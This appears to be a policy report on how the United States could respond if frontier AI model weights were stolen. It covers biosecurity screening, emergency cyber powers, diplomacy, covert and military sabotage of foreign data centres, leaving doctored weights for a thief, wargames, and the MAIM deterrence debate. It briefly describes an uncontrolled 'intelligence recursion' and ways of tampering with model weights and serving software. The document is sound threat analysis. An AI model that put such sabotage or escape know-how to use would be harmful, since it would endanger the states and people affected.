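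A thief who wanted to use the model to make a biological weapon would still need physical materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. A 2024 White House framework set screening standards for suppliers to federally funded researchers, and President Trump ordered a revision in May 2025. Rules tied to federal funding don't bind every private buyer or foreign supplier. After a theft, the health department could ask suppliers to tighten their checks, and the developer could tell them privately which organisms concerned it most. Tighter checks would do more to stop an amateur or a small terrorist group than a state with its own laboratories.

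### Who could order or pay for protection

The government can order urgent fixes on its own systems, but its powers over private ones vary by industry.

| Systems at risk | Who could order urgent protection |
|---|---|
| Civilian federal agencies | CISA, through an emergency directive |
| Military and intelligence systems | The Defense Department and the NSA |
| Pipelines and railways | The Transportation Security Administration |
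| The electricity grid | The energy secretary, if the president declares a grid security emergency |
| Most private software companies | No agency has a general power to do this |

The government can issue these orders quickly. CISA told civilian agencies to disconnect the affected SolarWinds products on the day the intrusions became public in December 2020. Pipeline companies received new security requirements within three weeks of the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack. Water utilities have been harder to regulate. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections, then withdrew the instruction about seven months later after several states sued.

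With most private companies, the government would have to rely on warnings and help. On July 14, 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives reports of flaws found with AI, ranks them and sends them to defenders. The clearinghouse had begun taking reports, but Commey notes that the announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone fixed the flaws. Rosen and Covino also want the Energy Department to buy computing power and negotiate access to frontier models for its own security research. Making such agreements before a theft would save time.

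Money could come from the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, for which Congress provided $100 million in 2021. The homeland security secretary can open the fund by declaring a significant incident if one has happened or is likely to happen imminently, and other resources probably won't be enough. The fund can pay for help to private companies as well as public bodies. Split among 5,000 hospitals and utilities, $100 million would be $20,000 each, so it would help more of them if CISA spent it on fixing software that many of them use. Officials would also have to decide that serious harm was likely before anyone had seen the thief use the model.

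## What could the United States do against a foreign state that holds the weights?

A foreign intelligence service can keep stolen weights on its own computers, where American courts and cloud companies can't reach them. The president would still have diplomatic, covert and military options. These might punish the thief, slow its use of the model or discourage future thefts, but none could reliably destroy every copy. If the thief were China or Russia, the harshest options could start a war between nuclear powers.

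| Option | Main legal basis | Who approves it | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private demand | The president's power over foreign relations | The president or secretary of state | Hours to days |
| Public accusation or expulsion of diplomats | The same power; the Vienna Convention on diplomatic relations allows expulsion without explanation | The White House | Days to months |
| Joint action with allies | The same power, plus each ally's own law | The president and each allied government | Weeks to months |
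| Military cyber operation | 10 USC 394 | The president, or the defence secretary if the president has delegated the decision | Hours if the military is already inside the network, otherwise months |
| Covert sabotage, online or physical | 50 USC 3093 | The president, in a written finding | Much the same |
| Open military strike | The president's powers as commander-in-chief | The president | Days to weeks |

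These options would normally go through the White House's cyber committee and the National Security Council, though the president can skip both. The United States could combine any of these options with sanctions and export bans.

### Private demands

The president could send a private message within hours, and the other government could respond without publicly backing down. Demanding that it delete the weights would probably be futile, because it could agree and keep a copy. It might be more willing to promise to guard the weights from criminals and not to publish them or pass them on, because an intelligence service has its own reasons to do these things.

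Those promises would be valuable. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider the public release of a powerful model worse than its theft by a rival state. A rival can be deterred to some extent, but terrorists who download the model are much harder to influence.

A private message would alert the thief that it had been caught, which could expose a spy or a tapped network. The thief would also probably deny the theft. But governments sometimes admit more in private than in public. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese officials at a closed meeting in Geneva in December 2024 had indirectly linked intrusions into American infrastructure to US support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as a tacit admission.

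### The 2015 breach and the 2015 agreement

In 2015 the Obama administration faced two kinds of Chinese hacking and treated them very differently.

The first was the theft of security-clearance records from the Office of Personnel Management. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, called China the leading suspect that June, but added that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did". He said American spies would have taken the same opportunity without hesitating. The *Washington Post* reported in July that the administration had decided not to blame China formally, partly because it didn't want to reveal its evidence. The government never announced a penalty for the breach.

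The second was the theft of business secrets. In August, US officials said they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. Xi Jinping was due in Washington the next month, and China sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, ahead to negotiate. On September 25 the two presidents announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for the commercial advantage of its companies. They also set up a hotline and twice-yearly meetings between ministers. The G20 countries endorsed a similar rule in November.

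The security company CrowdStrike said it saw hackers linked to China try to break into an American company the day after the announcement. Chinese break-ins then fell for a while, but the decline had begun before the agreement, so it is hard to say how much the sanctions threat achieved. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) notes that when a deterrent threat works, there is no attack to observe.

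The theft of frontier weights could fit either case. If China's spies gave the model to a Chinese company to sell, the theft would break the 2015 agreement. If the military used it to plan operations or break codes, China could call the theft ordinary espionage, which the agreement deliberately did not cover. China could also use the same weights for both purposes, and American officials might not know which came first.

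### Public accusation and allies

A public accusation warns other developers and gives allies a statement to endorse. The president can also expel diplomats or close a consulate. In July 2020 the State Department ordered China to close its Houston consulate, citing the protection of American intellectual property. China responded three days later by ordering the United States to close its consulate in Chengdu.

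Sanctions and expulsions punish spying but don't stop it. In April 2021 President Biden expelled ten Russian officials and imposed sanctions, partly over the SolarWinds espionage. Russia expelled ten Americans in return. In October, Microsoft reported that the Russian intelligence service behind SolarWinds had targeted at least 140 technology suppliers since May.

Allies can take steps that Washington can't, such as seizing a server on their own territory, expelling the thief's officers from their capitals and refusing entry to its front companies. But they may not agree on whom to blame. When the United States accused hackers tied to China's Ministry of State Security of the 2021 Exchange hacks, the European Union said only that the activity came from Chinese territory. Booz Allen's *Breaking Through* warns that China has moved from denying American accusations to contesting them, which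 could split allied responses. In 2024, for example, a Chinese government centre published reports describing Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group found in American infrastructure, as an American invention.

European governments have at least started to practise for AI-enabled cyber crises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers facing such a crisis. This is useful preparation for defending their own countries, but joining an American operation against China would be a much bigger commitment, especially for governments whose companies lost access to Anthropic's models without warning in June.

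### Cyber operations against the computers that run the model

The United States could try to delete the stolen weights, disrupt the software that serves them, or interfere with a data centre's power or cooling. Each option requires finding the right computers and breaking into them, which could take months if the network is not connected to the internet.

Congress has affirmed in 10 USC 394 that the military may conduct clandestine cyber operations to defend the country, including in response to a foreign power's hacking of a "United States person", a term that normally includes companies. The law classes these operations as traditional military activity, so they don't need the presidential finding that covert action requires. The defence secretary must report sensitive ones to Congress's defence committees within 48 hours. In 2018 President Trump signed a classified memorandum that let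 the defence secretary approve some operations without seeking White House approval. President Biden later revised it, and the public doesn't know what the current rules allow.

If the government wanted to hide its role and use the CIA, the president would have to sign a finding that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president can decide first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours. The president must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees before the operation starts, but in extraordinary circumstances can limit the notice to eight congressional leaders. The members notified can object to the operation but can't veto it.

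Breaking into the thief's network to find out what it is doing counts as intelligence collection, which needs neither a finding nor a military order, so spying would come first. It could also become a reason not to attack, because deleting the weights would show the thief that someone was inside the network. The general who runs the NSA also commands the military's hackers, and would have to weigh spying against attacking before advising the president.

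Cyber Command has tried mass deletion before. In November 2016, in Operation Glowing Symphony, it broke into accounts and servers that the Islamic State used for propaganda, changed the passwords and deleted files. According to the *Washington Post*, officials first argued over whether to notify the countries that hosted the servers, some of which were allies. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that much of the material had reappeared elsewhere. A state with a spare copy of stolen weights could recover faster, because reloading a terabyte from a portable drive takes about half an hour.

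Subtle damage might last longer. An intruder could alter the weights so that the model made more mistakes, but a careful thief would notice by comparing the file's hash with that of a spare copy. Tampering with the serving software would be harder to trace. The Stuxnet worm, which the *New York Times* attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010 while showing operators normal readings, but it only delayed Iran's programme.

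Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, concludes that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations. He expects AI to change this by weakening the obstacles, some more than others. For now, a cyber operation against a state holding stolen weights looks most useful for delaying that state by a few days, perhaps while software companies finish an urgent fix.

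### Giving the thief bad files

The United States carried out one of its more successful responses to large-scale technology theft without attacking the thief's own network. In 1981 France told President Reagan about a KGB officer, code-named Farewell, whose documents showed which Western technologies the Soviet Union was stealing and what it still wanted. Gus Weiss, a White House official at the time, later wrote in a CIA journal that the CIA had arranged for the Soviets to receive defective chips, flawed turbines and misleading plans. Western governments also expelled many of the Soviet officers involved.

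A thief who has one version of a model will probably want the next. The developer, with help from the FBI or the CIA, could leave a doctored version where the intruder would find it. The thief might waste weeks on a model that performed badly at important tasks, and might start to doubt the genuine copy it already had. If the file stayed on the developer's network, the operation might count as traditional counterintelligence, which doesn't need a covert-action finding.

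A capable lab would test the file before relying on it, and the developer would have to make sure its own staff and customers never used it. The trick also does nothing about the model already taken. But it is cheap and much less likely than sabotage to provoke retaliation.

### Physical sabotage

The president could order the CIA to sabotage a data centre or power supply, which would again require a finding, or order the military to bomb the target. Presidents of both parties have claimed the power to order limited strikes without asking Congress. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, the president must report to Congress within 48 hours and withdraw within 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension, unless Congress approves the operation.

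International law is a bigger obstacle. The UN Charter allows force in self-defence against an armed attack, and few governments would consider copying a file to be one. The administration would probably have to argue that the state was about to use the model for something much worse.

A strike would also leave most of the state's computing power intact. By the estimates in the previous section, destroying Huawei's huge Horinger site would remove about 4.5% of the computing power inside China, and a single eight-chip server elsewhere could still run a one-terabyte model. The state would lose more if it were using the model for work that needed a very large number of chips, such as automating AI research, but it could move that work to other sites.

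The American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 show how military action can go wrong even against a physical target. For months afterwards, international inspectors could not verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A weights file is far easier to move than uranium and can be copied in minutes. China also has several hundred nuclear weapons with which it could retaliate, while Iran had none.

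The benefit of a strike would be small compared with that risk. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China will match the hacking abilities of new frontier models in slightly less than a year, if it hasn't already. For most models, a successful strike would therefore gain the United States some months. A president might seriously consider one only if the stolen model could give its holder a lasting military advantage.

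### What players chose in exercises

RAND has tested how officials might react when they believe a rival has gained such an advantage. The tests were part of the same series of two-hour exercises as Smith and colleagues' Robot Insurgency game. Girven reports for RAND that the series included 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play, or about 13 players a session.

The most relevant scenario is Cyber Surprise (2026), in which China suddenly gains an advantage in AI for hacking. No American model is stolen, but the problem is similar because a rival has a dangerous model and the United States wants to take away its advantage. The players favoured an aggressive response, including acquiring or disrupting the Chinese model. They were less sure how to work with allies.

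A similar pattern appeared in six runs of another scenario, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. China announces a $200 billion effort to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months, and an American company then says it has built it first. Players who thought the first country to succeed would gain a decisive lead wanted a more aggressive response that would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Others worried about stability between the two countries, or put the dangers of the technology first and were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

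These results are better evidence of officials' instincts than of what a president would do. In Cyber Surprise, the Chinese advantage was part of the scenario, but after a real theft officials would have to establish how much the model mattered. The Two Moonshots players wanted a quick way to judge whether a lead would last. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, similarly urge the government to establish a framework for decisions about AI-enabled attacks.

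Other wargames have produced more caution. In CSIS's *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, players responded to massive cyberattacks on the United States, and they held back from retaliating against China and Russia because they were unsure who was responsible. In one game, Iran breached the Hoover Dam and killed thousands of people, and intelligence agencies were highly confident of its guilt. Players gave mixed answers when asked at the end of each game whether the country was at war. CSIS ran only a few games and cautioned that it had not tested each factor separately. Still, if players disagree about war after a massive cyberattack, a silent theft that has killed nobody seems unlikely to unite a real cabinet behind a strike.

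### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that powerful states can deter each other from pursuing the most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage those projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

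The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A state that had it alone might develop weapons that could defeat even a nuclear rival, and promises of peaceful use would not reassure its rivals. The most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement and might improve faster than anyone could control. Rivals would want to stop such a project and could do so, because it would need huge data centres that are hard to hide or bury. A government that expected sabotage would therefore have reason to hold back or accept inspections. The threatened responses would escalate from spying to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres.

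MAIM is poorly suited to stolen weights. It threatens projects still under way, but the thief already has a finished model. It also depends on large, visible targets, and the weights may be stored on drives in a dozen buildings. The threat would still have some force against a thief who used the stolen model to start a recursion, since that would again require many chips in places that satellites can see.

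Hendrycks and colleagues list the theft of weights as a form of covert sabotage, so it is one of the tools states would use to stop a rival from getting too far ahead. They also think it implausible that security could keep out a superpower. A follow-up essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), suggests that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting rivals' projects or stealing their best models. On that view, a theft that narrows the American lead could make a war less likely, and a violent response would undo that benefit.

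Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues, along with Jason Ross Arnold, criticised MAIM on the grounds that governments can't see each other's progress clearly and might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has this problem, and that MAIM would reduce it through agreed warnings, transparency and inspections. That is a fair answer for data centres, where inspectors could count the chips, but they could not search a whole country for a portable drive containing stolen weights.

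Rehman and colleagues also argued that the threat might not deter, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. David Abecassis made a similar point. The reply is that escalating pressure would still steer the state towards safer methods and force it to spend money on protection. If it refused to negotiate, its rivals would also learn something about its intentions. The critics' case is stronger for stolen weights, because the thief would lose only a copy, which it could replace the same day.

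Abecassis doubted that rivals would have time to react, because a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. Others complained that MAIM has no clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is one, and that vague threats can also deter. They note that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the US government has never defined exactly what would bring a military response.

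Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether a state could get far enough ahead to justify sabotage, and whether MAIM could work when retaliation is unreliable and attacks are hard to attribute. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM depends on pre-emption, so it can deter even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. Their answer allows for an anonymous saboteur, but it doesn't help a government that is unsure who has its weights and would have to find out before choosing a target.

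### How a response could escalate

The worst mistake would be to attack the wrong country. A freelance hacker may have sold the weights to a different government than the one suspected, or a thief may be running the model on hijacked servers in a third country. Damaging those servers would harm an uninvolved government, possibly an ally.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) observes that cyber conflicts have so far escalated within cyberspace but not out of it, which is some reassurance about operations that stay online. But it also warns that states have difficulty signalling their intentions in cyberspace. For example, a Chinese engineer who found American code in a data centre's cooling system would struggle to tell whether it was meant to stop one stolen model or to prepare for a war over Taiwan.

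Retaliation against the United States could be damaging even if it were limited to cyberattacks. After Stuxnet, hackers working for Iran spent months disrupting the websites of large American banks. China could do more damage than Iran did. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise with members of the House in which simulated Chinese cyberattacks disrupted West Coast ports for roughly three to five days, though trains and aircraft kept running.

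American data centres would be an obvious target for retaliation. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, so it has more to lose than any other country if governments come to see data centres as legitimate targets. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals fear they could no longer sabotage them, but an American developer trying to prevent theft would find that hard to follow.

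Treating espionage as grounds for attack would also set a precedent the United States could regret. American agencies steal foreign secrets too, and the Cyber Surprise players wanted to acquire China's model. If stealing a model justified bombing a data centre, China could claim the same right.

The thief could also retaliate without attacking anything, by publishing the weights. It might do so if it expected to lose its advantage or wanted to punish the United States.
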